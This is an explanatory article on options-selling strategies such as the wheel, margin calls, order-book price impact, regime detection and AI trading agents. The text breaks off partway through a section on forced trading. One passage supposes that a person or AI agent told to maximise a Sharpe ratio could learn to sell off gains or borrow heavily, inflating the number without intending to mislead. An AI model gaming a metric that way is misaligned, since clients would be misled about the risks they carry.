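# AI trading agents and tail risk: options-selling strategies, automated execution and the 2010 flash crash

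## Options, order books and the two meanings of tail risk

Investors can sell options to earn steady income from a calm stock market. The seller takes a fee from another investor for promising to buy or sell shares at a set price later. In most months the fee is profit, but a bad month can cost the seller many months of fees. One popular version, the wheel, repeats the sale in steps regular enough that a client can easily automate them.

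So a strategy that works only in calm markets ends up running automatically. This raises two questions: who bears the loss when the calm ends, and whether the software's own orders make the fall worse for everyone else. The second question arose in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within one afternoon. It now applies to AI systems that choose trades for their clients.

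### What an option seller promises

A *call* gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the *strike*, until a set date. A *put* gives its buyer the right to sell at the strike. The buyer pays the seller a *premium* up front, which the seller keeps whatever happens. One contract generally covers 100 shares.

*An Introduction to Options*, an investor bulletin from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), uses the example of a put on an invented company, ABC. The bulletin follows the buyer, but the seller's side is what matters here. On 1 December 2014, ABC trades at $72. The put has a strike price of $70, expires on the third Friday of the month and costs $2.20 a share, so the seller receives $220 for a contract on 100 shares. If ABC finishes at $75, the buyer has no reason to sell at $70, so the put expires worthless and the seller keeps the $220, earned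 in under three weeks.

If ABC drops to $60 instead, the buyer can exercise the put. The seller then receives a notice called an *assignment* and must pay $7,000 for shares worth $6,000. After counting the premium, the seller loses $780, about three and a half times the most the trade could have earned. If ABC becomes worthless, the loss is $6,780. The seller does not choose when the put is exercised. The OCC, the clearing house for US listed options, defines an American-style option as one the holder can exercise at any time before it expires.

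The premium depends partly on how much investors expect ABC to move. *Implied volatility* expresses that expectation as the yearly volatility that a standard pricing formula, usually Black–Scholes, needs as an input to produce the option's market price. With 18 days left, and ignoring interest, a premium of $2.20 for this put implies a volatility of about 49 percent a year. If investors get nervous about something else and the premium rises to $3.40 while ABC stays at $72, implied volatility rises to about 69 percent. Buying the put back would then cost $340, so the seller would have a paper loss of $120.

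Whether a paper loss matters depends on *margin*, the deposit a broker requires as security for the promise. A cautious seller sets aside the full $7,000 and can hold the position however far the shares fall, because the money to buy them is already available. Brokers often accept much less. If the deposit were $1,500 a contract (an invented figure; formulas differ), the same $7,000 would support four puts, and a fall to $60 would cost the seller $3,120 instead of $780. The broker also recalculates the deposit as the position loses value, and can close the position if the seller does not send more money.

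The frequency of bad months also changes. The financial economists Ang and Timmermann note that markets often change their behaviour abruptly and that the change often persists. They give the example of the global financial crisis, which from its start brought lasting changes in the average, volatility and correlations of stock returns. A *regime* is a period in which returns, volatility and liquidity follow a stable pattern that can end abruptly. An option seller's track record usually comes from one regime, so thirty winning months in a calm one are poor evidence of how the strategy will perform in the month the calm ends.

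### How an order moves a price

To move the price of ABC, somebody has to send an order to the exchange, where it meets the *order book*, the list of all offers to buy and sell that are still waiting. More than half of the world's financial markets work this way, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A *limit order* sets a price and joins the list if nobody will trade at that price yet. A *market order* trades immediately against the best offers on the list. The *bid* is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, the *ask* is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, and the *spread* is the gap between them.

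Many of the waiting offers come from *market makers*, traders who, in the description given by *The price impact of order book events* (2009), post limit orders on both sides of the book in the hope of earning part of the spread. The number of shares waiting at a price is the *depth* there. Suppose that on a bad afternoon these are all the bids for ABC:

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Running total |
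|---|---|---|
| $60.00 | 300 | 300 |
| $59.95 | 200 | 500 |
| $59.80 | 400 | 900 |
| $58.50 | 100 | 1,000 |

A market order to sell 100 shares fills at $60.00 and leaves the bid where it was. An order to sell 500 uses up the first two rows, and the bid drops to $59.80. Traders say such an order "walks the book". An order to sell 1,000 exhausts the bids, and the last hundred shares sell at $58.50. An order to sell 1,200 leaves 200 shares without a buyer, and the next price is whatever a new buyer bids.

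An order's *price impact* is the change in price it causes. For the 1,000-share order, the impact was small for the seller, who received $59.76 on average, 0.4 percent below the starting bid. But the last traded price, which everyone else sees, is down 2.5 percent, so any program that tracks it has recorded a sharp fall.

If a market maker cancels the two middle rows before the order arrives, an order for 400 shares is enough to empty the book and bring the price to $58.50. Prices can therefore fall further without anybody selling more, because buyers have withdrawn. *Liquidity*, the capacity of a market to absorb orders without a large change in price, has several components. Gould and colleagues repeat a classic list from the economist Albert Kyle: the cost of trading in and out over a short time, the size of order needed to shift the price, and the speed with which prices recover from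 a shock that carried no information. In a flash crash, much smaller orders than usual can shift the price, but the speed of recovery is largely unaffected.

### Two tail risks that can come apart

*Tail risk* is the risk of rare, very large losses. People use the phrase both for the risk to a single investor (*account tail risk*) and for the risk of extreme price moves, which affect everybody who has to trade at those prices (*market tail risk*).

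If ABC falls to $50 on bad earnings, the seller with four puts on margin loses $7,120, which is more than the whole account held. Most of this loss is a transfer to the buyers of the puts, and no shares have to reach the order book for it to happen. If the broker then sells the 400 shares the client had to buy, the order book for a large company can absorb them on an ordinary day without a change in ABC's price.

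Conversely, a crash can leave an account almost unharmed. Someone owns 100 shares of ABC, and the price falls from $72 to $50 and recovers to $71 within twenty minutes. This owner has borrowed nothing and left no orders with the broker, and has a paper loss of $100. A neighbour with the same shares had left a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price fell to a chosen level. That order might well have filled near $50, in which case the neighbour missed the recovery. The damage each owner suffered in the same crash depended on whether something forced a trade.

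Protecting an account can endanger the market, because selling after a loss makes the seller safer but pushes the price down for everyone else. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) dispute the assumption, basic to much bank regulation, that a system is safe if every institution in it is. In their model, each institution prudently cuts its holdings when its losses mount, and together these cuts deepen the crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI, treating a faulty agent as one firm's problem but a fault in a model that many agents run on as a risk shared by all their owners.

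Numbers show why sharing matters so much. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, writes the market's total order as a weighted sum of individual ones,

Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_N q_N,

where qᵢ is what participant i actually trades and wᵢ is that participant's weight in the market. Imagine a thousand small accounts, each of which either buys or sells 100 shares. If they decide independently, as if by coin flips, purchases and sales mostly cancel, and the net order is typically around 3,000 shares. If they all sell, it is 100,000. No single account has grown, and each is still too small to matter alone.

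### Amplification, and how to test for it

News can justify a large fall in price. If a company loses its main customer, its shares ought to drop, and quickly. Danielsson and colleagues split price movements into a part that reflects news and a part that comes from traders' responses to the movement. The second part is *amplification*. If bad news justifies a drop of 2 percent and traders' reactions bring the total fall to 5 percent, amplification accounts for 3 percentage points. They note that in formal models, amplification can be many times larger than the initial shock.

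*Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) compares traders who must sell when prices fall to the pedestrians on London's Millennium Bridge. The bridge began to shake violently within moments of its opening in June 2000, although nothing had hit it. In the paper's account, a slight sway made the pedestrians all adjust their footing at the same moment and in the same direction, which pushed the bridge further, just as forced selling pushes prices down further. The engineers found that extra walkers made little difference up to a threshold of 156 people, but with ten more the wobble grew sharply.

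Traders' reactions can also steady a price. In the 2013 model, institutions with plenty of capital buy when prices fall, and volatility stays below the level that outside shocks alone would produce. When their capital runs low, the same institutions sell, and volatility rises sharply. A trader who dampens price falls under some conditions may amplify them under others, so a good record in quiet markets offers little reassurance.

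For these reasons, heavy selling by computers during a crash proves little about whether they made it worse. They may also have been buying heavily, or people in their place might have sold just as much. The useful test is to compare two price paths after the same initial shock, one with the automated traders' reactions and one without them. Suppose the price falls 5 percent with them. They amplified the fall if it would otherwise have been 2 percent, and cushioned it if it would have been 6 percent. Nobody observes the second path, so researchers have to infer it from trading records or generate it in a simulation. Both methods require an assumption about who would have traded instead.

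### Trading algorithms and AI trading agents

That assumption matters more once the automated traders are of different kinds. A *trading algorithm* is a program that places orders by rules fixed in advance. A complete algorithm could be "Every Monday, sell one put 5 percent below the current price." An *AI trading agent* is a system in which a language model, or another model that learned its behaviour from data, chooses the trades and can place them without a person approving each one. A client might ask only that it earn income from options and lose no more than 10 percent. The agent could then read the news, sell a put, skip a week or drop the plan.

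Regulators' wording roughly reflects the difference. The glossary entry *algorithmic trading*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covers trading in which a computer algorithm sets details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. The law behind it, in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, refers to automated decisions made "according to pre-determined parameters". By contrast, FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for 2026 from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes AI agents as able to plan and act "without predefined rules or logic programming".

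EU law may still put AI agents and other trading software in the same category. In a February 2026 briefing, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, interpreted "algorithmic trading" broadly. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the term covers any trading in which an algorithm determines any parameter of an order beyond routing, even if a person intervenes before the order is sent. An AI agent would normally qualify, as would much software that isn't described as AI.

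For market behaviour, the more useful distinction is how much of the decision the machine makes. Gong describes a progression from automating rules to automating predictions and then the whole workflow from information to order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, finds the last stage in systems that repeatedly take in market information, store past experience, reason about what to do, trade, and adjust to the result. Real products mix the stages. For example, an agent may decide to sell and then pass the order to a conventional algorithm that splits it into small pieces.

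The approval step also matters, because a recommendation affects prices only once someone acts on it. Gong separates what an agent recommends from what its owner's limits and approval rules allow, and notes that two agents with similar recommendations can differ greatly in how fast and on what scale those recommendations reach the market. An assistant that proposes a trade and waits for the client's approval is therefore not an AI trading agent in the sense used here, though it comes close to being one if the client approves every trade.

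It is not obvious whether a conventional algorithm or an AI agent would behave better in a crash. An engineer can, at least in principle, tell from an algorithm's code how it would respond to a 5 percent fall. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. But an agent might recognise an absurd price and decline to sell at it, which a program with one fixed selling rule cannot do.

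So the test for AI agents needs a second baseline, a market full of older trading programs. This is the realistic alternative to a market with AI agents because, as CMS reports, ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms to be the exception now. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes this comparison in simulation by replacing algorithmic traders with language-model agents of varying capability and measuring how the market changes.

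## How an options-selling wheel makes and loses money

The wheel starts with a *cash-secured put*, a put whose seller keeps enough cash in the account to buy the shares. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a client sells a 30-day put on it with a strike of $95, for $1.20 a share. The client collects $120 on one 100-share contract and sets aside $9,500 to buy the shares if required. If the share finishes the month above $95, the put expires worthless and the client sells another. That earns 1.3 percent on the cash for the month, or about 15 percent a year if every put expires worthless.

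If the share finishes at $93 instead, the buyer exercises the put and the client has to pay $95 a share, or $93.80 after the premium. The client now owns 100 shares and sells a *covered call*, a call on shares the seller already owns. A 30-day call with a strike of $95 might bring in $2 a share. If the share then climbs to $97, the call's buyer takes the shares for $95, and traders say the shares have been "called away". The client now holds cash again and sells the next put. Over the two months the client has earned $3.20 a share, although the share is $3 cheaper than at the start.

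Selling a put and selling a call sound like opposite bets, but when cash backs the put and shares back the call, they are the same bet. If S is the share price on the expiry date, then

95 − max(95 − S, 0) = S − max(S − 95, 0) = min(S, 95).

The left side is $95 in cash minus what the put seller has to pay out. The middle is the share price minus the gain the call seller gives up. With either position, the client ends the month with the share price or $95, whichever is lower, plus the premium. Switching from puts to calls therefore doesn't make the wheel any safer, because in both halves the client bears the losses if the share falls below $95 and gives up the gains if it rises above that.

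### When the share falls to $70

Suppose the share drops to $70 in the first month. The client pays $95 for it and has lost $23.80 a share after the premium, or $2,380 on the contract. At $1.20 a month, that is about 20 months of premium. Someone who had bought the share at $100 would have lost $30, but would get the full gain if the price recovered.

The wheel's next step is to sell a call, which can lock in the loss. Assume the fall has raised implied volatility to 50 percent. A 30-day call at the old strike of $95 is then worth about 7 cents by the Black–Scholes formula. At that rate, the client would need 340 months to earn back the loss. A call at $75 pays much more, about $2.10. But if the share rebounds to $95 during the month, the call's buyer takes it for $75. The client paid $93.80 a share and has received $77.10 including the premium, a permanent loss of $16.70. Without the call,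 the rebound would have left the client with a profit of $1.20 a share.

A client can refuse to sell calls below the purchase price and wait. That is reasonable, but the income stops, and the client then just owns a share that has fallen a long way. With an automated program, the client may not get to make that choice. If the program's rule is to sell the call with a strike nearest to 5 percent above the current price, it will sell the $75 call without anyone noticing that this gives up any rebound above $75.

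### What the premium pays for

The usual reason given for selling options is that buyers overpay for them. The *volatility risk premium* is the amount by which the volatility priced into options exceeds, on average, the volatility that follows. Lee, Edwards and Shah (2026), in *Defining Paths with Options-Based Index Strategies*, measure it with the VIX, an index of the volatility that S&P 500 options imply for the next 30 days. Over 20 years, the VIX was on average 3.3 percentage points higher than the volatility that followed. Cboe's *White Paper Shows Volatility Risk Premium Facilitated Higher Risk-Adjusted Returns* reports a gap of 4.2 points for 1990 to 2018, with implied volatility at 19.3 percent and realised volatility at 15.1 percent.

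In the example, a price of $1.20 implies a volatility of about 28 percent. If the share's real volatility were 3.3 points lower, the same formula would value the put at about 91 cents. About 29 cents of the $1.20 premium would then be expected profit. The client should expect to pay back the other 91 cents on average, though the amount will be zero in some months and twenty times as much in others. This is only an illustration, since the 3.3 points come from an index and not from a single company.

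It is less clear whether the 29 cents is a bargain for sellers or fair compensation for their risk. Lee and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that more investors want to hedge with options than want to sell them, which pushes prices up. Sellers also have reason to demand extra, because puts on the stock market cost them most when shares are falling and their other investments are probably losing too. A loss then hurts more than the same loss in a good year, so sellers want to be paid more than the average payout for bearing it.

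Some of the measured returns look too high for that. *Option Strategies* cites a study by Coval and Shumway of selling straddles (a put and a call with the same strike) on the S&P 500. The trade earned an average of 3.15 percent a week, but with weekly volatility of 19 percent. Options may have been too expensive, or the sample may have included fewer crashes than investors had reason to fear. Economists call the second possibility a "peso problem", after the years when Mexican interest rates reflected a devaluation that had not yet happened. A longer record should help to tell the two explanations apart.

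### The record since 1986

Cboe, the Chicago exchange operator, calculates an index for each half of the wheel. PUT tracks a portfolio that holds Treasury bills and each month sells a put on the S&P 500 with a strike at the current index level. BXM tracks one that holds the S&P 500 and each month sells a one-month call at the current level. Both differ somewhat from a wheel on a single stock, because an index of 500 companies can't go bankrupt as one company can, and because their strikes are closer to the market price than a $95 strike is on a $100 stock. But they have a longer history than any individual's wheel.

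According to Cboe (2025), PUT returned 6.7 percent a year from January 2007 to September 2025, against 10.7 percent for the S&P 500 with dividends. Over that period, $100 would have grown to about $340 in PUT and $670 in the S&P 500. PUT's annual volatility was lower, at 10.9 percent against 15.5 percent. Its worst *drawdown*, the fall from a peak to the following low, was 32.7 percent, against 50.9 percent for the S&P 500, and both occurred in the financial crisis.

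The *Sharpe ratio* combines return and volatility into one number. It is

(average return − interest rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns,

where the standard deviation measures how widely returns vary around their average. Since 2007 PUT has scored 0.49 and the S&P 500 0.60, so the smoother ride did not make up for the lower return.

PUT looks much better in older studies. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that PUT returned 10.1 percent a year from July 1986 to December 2015, compared with 9.8 percent for the S&P 500, with Sharpe ratios of 0.67 and 0.47. But Cboe launched PUT only in June 2007, so most of that record is a back-test, a calculation of what the rules would have earned on past prices. *Options-based benchmark indices*, a scholarly review, splits the sample and concludes that limited data account for most of the outperformance in earlier studies. The period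 since 2007 may make the strategy look too weak, because it contains one of the strongest bull markets on record, and a seller of upside lags in such markets.

BXM has done slightly worse. Lee and colleagues give 5.3 percent a year since 2000, against 8.1 for the S&P 500. First Trust's *An Update on Covered Call Returns* (2026) lists BXM's results by calendar year, and together with Cboe's figures for PUT they show where the shortfall comes from:

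| Year | S&P 500 | PUT | BXM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −4.4% | −5.9% | −4.8% |
| 2019 | 31.5% | 13.5% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 18.4% | 2.1% | −2.8% |
| 2021 | 28.7% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| 2022 | −18.1% | −7.7% | −11.4% |
| 2023 | 26.3% | 14.3% | 11.8% |
| 2024 | 25.0% | 17.8% | 20.1% |

In 2020, the $70 trap happened across the whole market. Share prices collapsed in February and March and then recovered, and the S&P 500 ended the year up 18.4 percent. BXM took most of the fall, then gave away much of the rebound because each month it sold a new call at whatever level the market had reached. It ended the year with a loss. In 2008, prices fell for most of the year, and BXM lost 28.7 percent while the S&P 500 lost 37.0 percent. Premiums rose as investors grew more frightened, which reduced BXM's loss. Monthly option selling seems to hold up better in a long decline than in a sharp fall followed by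 a quick recovery.

The speed of the recovery matters a great deal, though. If the market crashes and recovers within the life of one option, a fully backed seller who does nothing will usually lose nothing, since only the price at expiry counts. The worst case is a fall just before expiry and a rebound just after. So a cash-secured wheel, like the owner of ABC who had left no stop-loss order, should lose almost nothing in a flash crash that lasts an afternoon.

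Recent figures fit the same pattern. BXM returned 8.9 percent in 2025, half the S&P 500's return. When shares fell in early 2026, it lost less than the market, down 1.9 percent by 20 March against 4.7 percent. In July 2026, the kind of quiet month the strategy is meant for, the S&P 500 slipped slightly while BXM rose 1.8 percent and PUT rose 1.2 percent, according to Cboe's *Index Insights* (2026).

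Clients can easily mistake the premium for the return. Lee and colleagues estimate that BXM collected premiums worth 20.8 percent a year over the past two decades, several times what it earned. They warn that a fund that paid out all its premiums would probably deplete its value eventually. Selling options more often can raise premiums without raising returns. In Cboe's *New Research Shows Options-Based Strategies Can Generate Higher Gross Premiums*, the WPUT index, which sells puts weekly, collected 37.1 percent a year and PUT collected 22.1 percent, yet WPUT had the lower return. This matters for automated trading because software makes weekly or daily selling almost effortless.

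Real funds have not always matched the indices either. According to a blog post from the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, an equal mix of option-based mutual funds would have had a worst drawdown not much smaller than the S&P 500's between 1998 and 2018.

### Why a good record proves little

An individual client usually has a couple of years of results, if that. To see how much they are worth, simplify the example so that each month has only two possible outcomes. Either the put expires worthless and the client earns $1.20, or the share crashes to $70 and the client loses $23.80. If p is the probability of a crash, the client breaks even on average when

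1.20 × (1 − p) = 23.80 × p,

which gives p = 1.20 ÷ 25 = 4.8 percent a month. A client facing exactly that risk has no expected profit at all. The chance of getting through two years without a crash is still 0.952²⁴, or 31 percent. Out of a thousand such clients, about 307 would have a perfect record, and those are presumably the ones who would recommend the strategy. Even if the true crash risk were twice as high, so that the client lost $1.20 a month on average, the chance of two perfect years would be 9 percent.

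The model overstates how often shares crash because it treats every loss as a fall to $70. In reality, many smaller losses would use up some of the premium, and a fall to $70 would be rarer. That makes the problem worse, because a trading record can go longer without a crash.

Lo (2001) calculates how much data it takes to estimate the probability of a rare event in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*. With T independent observations, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/T. For an event with a 5 percent chance each year, reducing that error to one percentage point takes 475 years of data. For the monthly crash above, it would take 457 months, or 38 years, and the true probability would have to stay the same throughout.

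Lo also created a hypothetical hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how impressive such a strategy can look. The fund starts with $10 million and sells S&P 500 puts with strikes about 7 percent below the market, putting up margin instead of the full cash. In a simulation using actual market prices from 1992 to 1999, it gains 2,721 percent, while the S&P 500 gains 367 percent. It loses money in only 6 of 96 months, and its Sharpe ratio is 1.94, about double the market's. The strategy requires no skill at picking investments, and a short program could run it.

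The fund had one bad patch, in August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3 and then 16.2 percent, about a third of its value, after Russia defaulted on its debt. It made the money back by November and finished the year up 87 percent. The economist James Hamilton, retelling the story on the blog Econbrowser, pointed out that if the fund carries on long enough, some market fall will be large enough to wipe out the capital behind its margin. This has happened to real investors. *Option Strategies* quotes a letter that Victor Niederhoffer, a well-known hedge fund manager, sent to clients after very large losses: "We were successful for a long time. This time we did not succeed".

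Lo's second imaginary fund trades only ordinary shares, but it buys more when the price falls and sells when it rises, in amounts that reproduce the profits and losses of having sold a put. In one week the share price drops from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund's holding grows from 5,850 shares to 33,013. If the fund had hundreds of holdings like this, an investor could see every position and still miss the risk. A client who tells a trading program to avoid options but lets it buy every dip could miss the same risk.

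### How option selling inflates the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is meant to adjust returns for risk, but before a crash it makes this strategy look better than it is. In the two-outcome example, every return over 24 months without a crash is exactly $1.20, so the standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite, even though the strategy has no expected profit.

Option selling's high Sharpe ratio is partly due to a short record. But *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows that selling options raises the ratio even when crashes are included at their true frequency. The ratio uses volatility to measure risk, and unusually large gains increase volatility just as losses do. A manager who sells off the largest gains therefore gives up some return but also lowers measured volatility, and can use the premium to raise the average return.

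In one example, shares are expected to return 15 percent a year with 15 percent volatility, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Holding the shares alone gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. A manager with no ability to predict prices can raise it to 0.731 by also selling calls close to the current price, or to 0.743 by selling calls 12 percent above the market and puts 12 percent below it. The theoretical maximum is 0.748. The strategy with puts sells about 2.6 of them for every unit of shares, so in a severe fall it would lose several times as much as the shares alone.

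They also calculate that a manager who has had a poor start can get the best Sharpe ratio by borrowing heavily for the rest of the period, which an investor would hardly want. A person or an AI agent told to maximise the Sharpe ratio could arrive at both tricks without intending to mislead anyone.

Goetzmann and colleagues describe an investor that seems to have been misled by such numbers. A Dallas hedge fund boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998, apparently in part because it had sold puts on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago invested in it and lost nearly $43 million.

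*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007) derives a better measure, which managers cannot game in these ways. It resembles the average of a utility function over the return history, so one very large loss counts for much more than several small losses with the same total. But it still uses only past returns. If a client's two-year record doesn't include a crash, no formula applied to those returns can show how much the client would lose in one.

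### Noticing that the regime has changed

A client might accept all this and still hope to stop selling when conditions turn. The standard way to think about that is a regime-switching model, whose best-known form comes from a 1989 paper by the same James Hamilton. *Neural Networks and Value at Risk* (2020) describes the common version with two states, a bull market and a bear market. The return on day t is

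rₜ = μ(zₜ) + σ(zₜ) × εₜ,

where zₜ is the state, 1 or 2, and εₜ is random noise. Each state has its own average return μ and volatility σ. Every day there is a small fixed probability of a switch to the other state, and it depends only on the state today. Nobody can observe zₜ. A trader sees the returns and has to work out from them which state is more likely.

This takes time. Suppose the share's typical daily move is 1.5 percent in the calm state and 3 percent in the turbulent one, with an average of zero in both. The trader begins 99 percent sure that the market is calm. Then the share moves by 3 percent. By the formula for the bell curve, such a move is 2.24 times as likely in the turbulent state, so the probability of turbulence rises from 1 percent to about 2. After five such days in a row it is 36 percent, and after six it is 56. (This leaves out the small chance of a switch during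 those days.)

If all six moves were falls, the share has gone from $100 to about $83. The client who sold the $95 put is down at least $10.50 a share before turbulence is clearly the better guess. A single fall of 7.5 percent would be far more informative, raising the probability of turbulence to 98 percent at once, but the client would take the loss at the same time.

A change in a share's average return is even harder to detect than a change in its volatility. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (2026) gives the number of observations needed to tell two averages apart as about σ²/Δ², where σ is the volatility and Δ is the difference between the averages. If a share gains an average of 0.05 percent a day in good times and loses an average of 0.20 percent a day in bad times, with daily volatility of 1.5 percent, detecting the change takes about 36 trading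 days, while the client's put lasts about 21.

Many trading programs judge the market by a fixed window of recent days. If the regime switches within that window, some of the data come from the old regime. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* proves that such a switch leads to the wrong answer exactly half the time, averaged over all its possible positions in the window and both directions of change. A longer window reduces the noise but is more likely to contain a switch.

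Reacting to every hint of trouble is not a solution either, because most bad weeks pass. A client who panics buys back the put when it is expensive and then misses the premiums that follow. Engelund (2026), in *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models*, treats the decision as a choice of when to raise the alarm. If θ is the moment the regime changes and τ the moment of the alarm, the aim is to minimise

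b × P(τ < θ) + c × E[max(τ − θ, 0)].

The first term is the probability of a false alarm multiplied by its cost, b. The second is the average delay multiplied by its cost per day, c. Lowering one term generally raises the other. In Engelund's simulations, a rule designed around this trade-off does better than simpler rules, but it cannot eliminate the delay.

For an option seller, c also varies. In the example, the seller loses little on the put while the share drifts from $100 to $96, but loses almost a dollar for each further dollar the share falls once it is well below $95. A few days' delay can therefore cause a small loss or a ruinous one, depending on how fast prices move, which the client does not know in advance.

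Tests on real markets suggest that small delays matter. *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) tests strategies that hold a share index in good regimes and move into cash in bad ones. Its main results assume that the trade happens one day after the signal. With a five-day delay, for instance because a manager has to approve the trade, the standard regime-switching model did worse than simply holding the index in Germany and Japan. A different model, whose signals change less often, kept a Sharpe ratio at least comparable to the index's even with a two-week delay. So better detection is possible, and software can remove the wait for approval, but evidence of a regime change still takes days to build up. These tests don't show whether AI agents trade any better when regimes change.

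### The case for selling options

Option selling can still be sensible despite these risks. Lo compares it to catastrophe reinsurance, a respectable business in which companies earn steady premiums and occasionally pay for a hurricane. Reinsurers survive because they know roughly what a disaster would cost them and hold enough capital to cover it, and an option seller can try to do the same.

The best evidence for selling puts comes from firms with an interest in the strategy, though their numbers are sound, if limited. *Uncovering the Equity Index PutWrite Strategy*, from Neuberger Berman, an asset manager that runs such strategies, reports that the PUT index returned 9.9 percent a year from December 1990 to March 2017, compared with 10.1 percent for the S&P 500. PUT had about two-thirds of the volatility, and its worst drawdown was 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for the S&P 500. For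 a retired investor who would sell everything after a 50 percent loss, PUT could well be the better choice, even with the larger shortfall seen since 2007.

How much a fall in the share price hurts an account depends first on the size of the position. One contract at $95 ties up $9,500. In an account of $95,000, a fall to $70 costs 2.5 percent. Ten contracts on the same share would cost 25 percent. Spreading the ten contracts over ten companies helps if one company has bad news, but much less in a general crash. Lo gives an example of two funds that are nearly unrelated in normal times, but a common shock hits both once in a thousand periods. Over the whole history, the correlation between their returns is about 0.01, where 1 would mean they move in lockstep. During the shock, it is about 0.9. Wheels on ten companies can look just as independent until all ten shares fall below their strikes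 in the same month.

A longer horizon also improves the client's odds, but slowly. If the client in the two-outcome model earns an average of 29 cents a month, which means a monthly crash risk of 3.6 percent instead of 4.8, the chance of being ahead is 64 percent after one year and 73 percent after ten. The odds improve only if the client keeps selling after a crash, but many people stop then, when premiums are high and the account has just taken its worst loss.

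Full cash backing matters most in a crash. The client still loses the same amount at $70, but can keep the shares and wait, as the cautious seller of the ABC put could. PUT follows the same principle by limiting the number of puts so that the portfolio's value cannot fall below zero. Capital Decimation Partners could not count on being able to wait because it put up only margin.

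## How a losing position turns into forced trading

A client who has set aside $9,500 for the $95 put never has to sell anything in a crash. If the put is assigned, its holder delivers the shares directly to the client, so no sell order reaches the exchange. This is easy to miss because the account shows a large loss as the market falls.

A *forced trade* is an order that a margin call, stop-loss, rebalancing rule or hedge requires regardless of price. The basic wheel strategy, when fully backed by cash, doesn't require forced trades. Clients create the need for them, usually by borrowing and sometimes by giving their software rules meant to make the account safer.

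### Selling the same put on margin

In a margin account, the client can sell the $95 put with far less cash. Cboe's *Overview of Margin Requirements for Options* gives the US minimum for a put on a single company: the premium, plus 20 percent of the share price, minus the amount by which the share price exceeds the strike. With the share at $100, that is

1.20 + 20.00 − 5.00 = $16.20 a share.

The rules also set a minimum deposit of the premium plus 10 percent of the strike, but at $10.70 it is too low to matter here. Under Cboe's *Margin Manual* (2021), the premium counts towards the deposit, so the client supplies only $15 a share, or $1,500 a contract. Brokers can ask for more. If the share falls to $70, the loss of $23.80 uses up the $15 and leaves the client owing the broker $8.80 a share.

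The broker asks for more money well before that. It recalculates the requirement using the put's current value instead of the original premium. The table assumes the share falls soon after the put is sold and implied volatility stays at 28 percent.

| Share price | Value of the put | 20% of share price | Deduction | Required per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1.20 | $20.00 | $5.00 | $16.20 |
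| $95 | $3.00 | $19.00 | none | $22.00 |
| $90 | $6.10 | $18.00 | none | $24.10 |
| $85 | $10.30 | $17.00 | none | $27.30 |
| $70 | $25.00 | $14.00 | none | $39.00 |

A client who deposited the minimum would get a *margin call*, a demand for more money, after the first dollar of the fall. Most people keep more than the minimum in the account. Suppose a client with $9,500 sells four puts instead of one and collects $480. The account then holds $9,980, or $24.95 for each of the 400 shares the puts cover, and the margin call comes when the share price falls to about $88.50. If implied volatility jumps to 50 percent as the price falls, the puts cost more at every share price and the margin call comes at about $93.

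If the client doesn't pay, the broker closes positions. At $85 the account can support three puts but not four, so the broker pays about $1,030 to buy back one that the client had sold for $120. This might help the client, since at $70 the four puts together would have lost $9,520, slightly more than the client had. But if the share climbs back above $95 by expiry, a cash-backed seller keeps the whole premium, while this client has lost $910 on a put that expired worthless.

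Assignment can also cause problems, even after a small fall. Suppose the share finishes the month at $94 and the client has to buy 400 shares for $38,000. Under the rules Cboe describes, a margin customer pays for half of a share purchase, which here is $19,000. The account holds only $9,980, so the client must add about $9,000 or sell shares. For a cash-backed client, the same assignment is a routine step in the wheel.

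The speed of forced trading varies. Cboe's rules give clients up to 15 business days to meet a maintenance call, though brokers often want the money sooner. A half-hour crash could be over before a client has to respond. That delay may shrink in the US under new rules announced in FINRA's *Margin Standards* (2026). The rules took effect on 4 June 2026 and replace the old day-trading requirements, including the $25,000 minimum for frequent day traders. According to Orrick's *FINRA replaces day trading margin requirements with new intraday margin standards* (2026), an account must now have enough equity for its exposure at any point in the trading day, and brokers have until October 2027 to phase in the change. Smaller accounts can therefore day trade more freely, which suits automated programs, but their brokers will be checking their equity while prices are falling.

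OptionSellers.com, a Florida firm run by James Cordier, sold commodity options for its clients on margin, including calls on natural gas. A call seller who doesn't own the gas has no maximum loss. On 14 November 2018, natural gas futures rose about 18 percent. The broker, INTL FCStone, closed all the positions in about 300 accounts, and many clients lost everything they had invested and still owed the broker money. A person had chosen these trades, and the losses occurred without a stock market crash.

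### From a bought-back put to a share sale

When the broker buys back a put at $85, it trades an option, not shares. The trade can still affect the share price because the other side is often a dealer, a professional trader who makes money from the spread and does not want to bet on the share.

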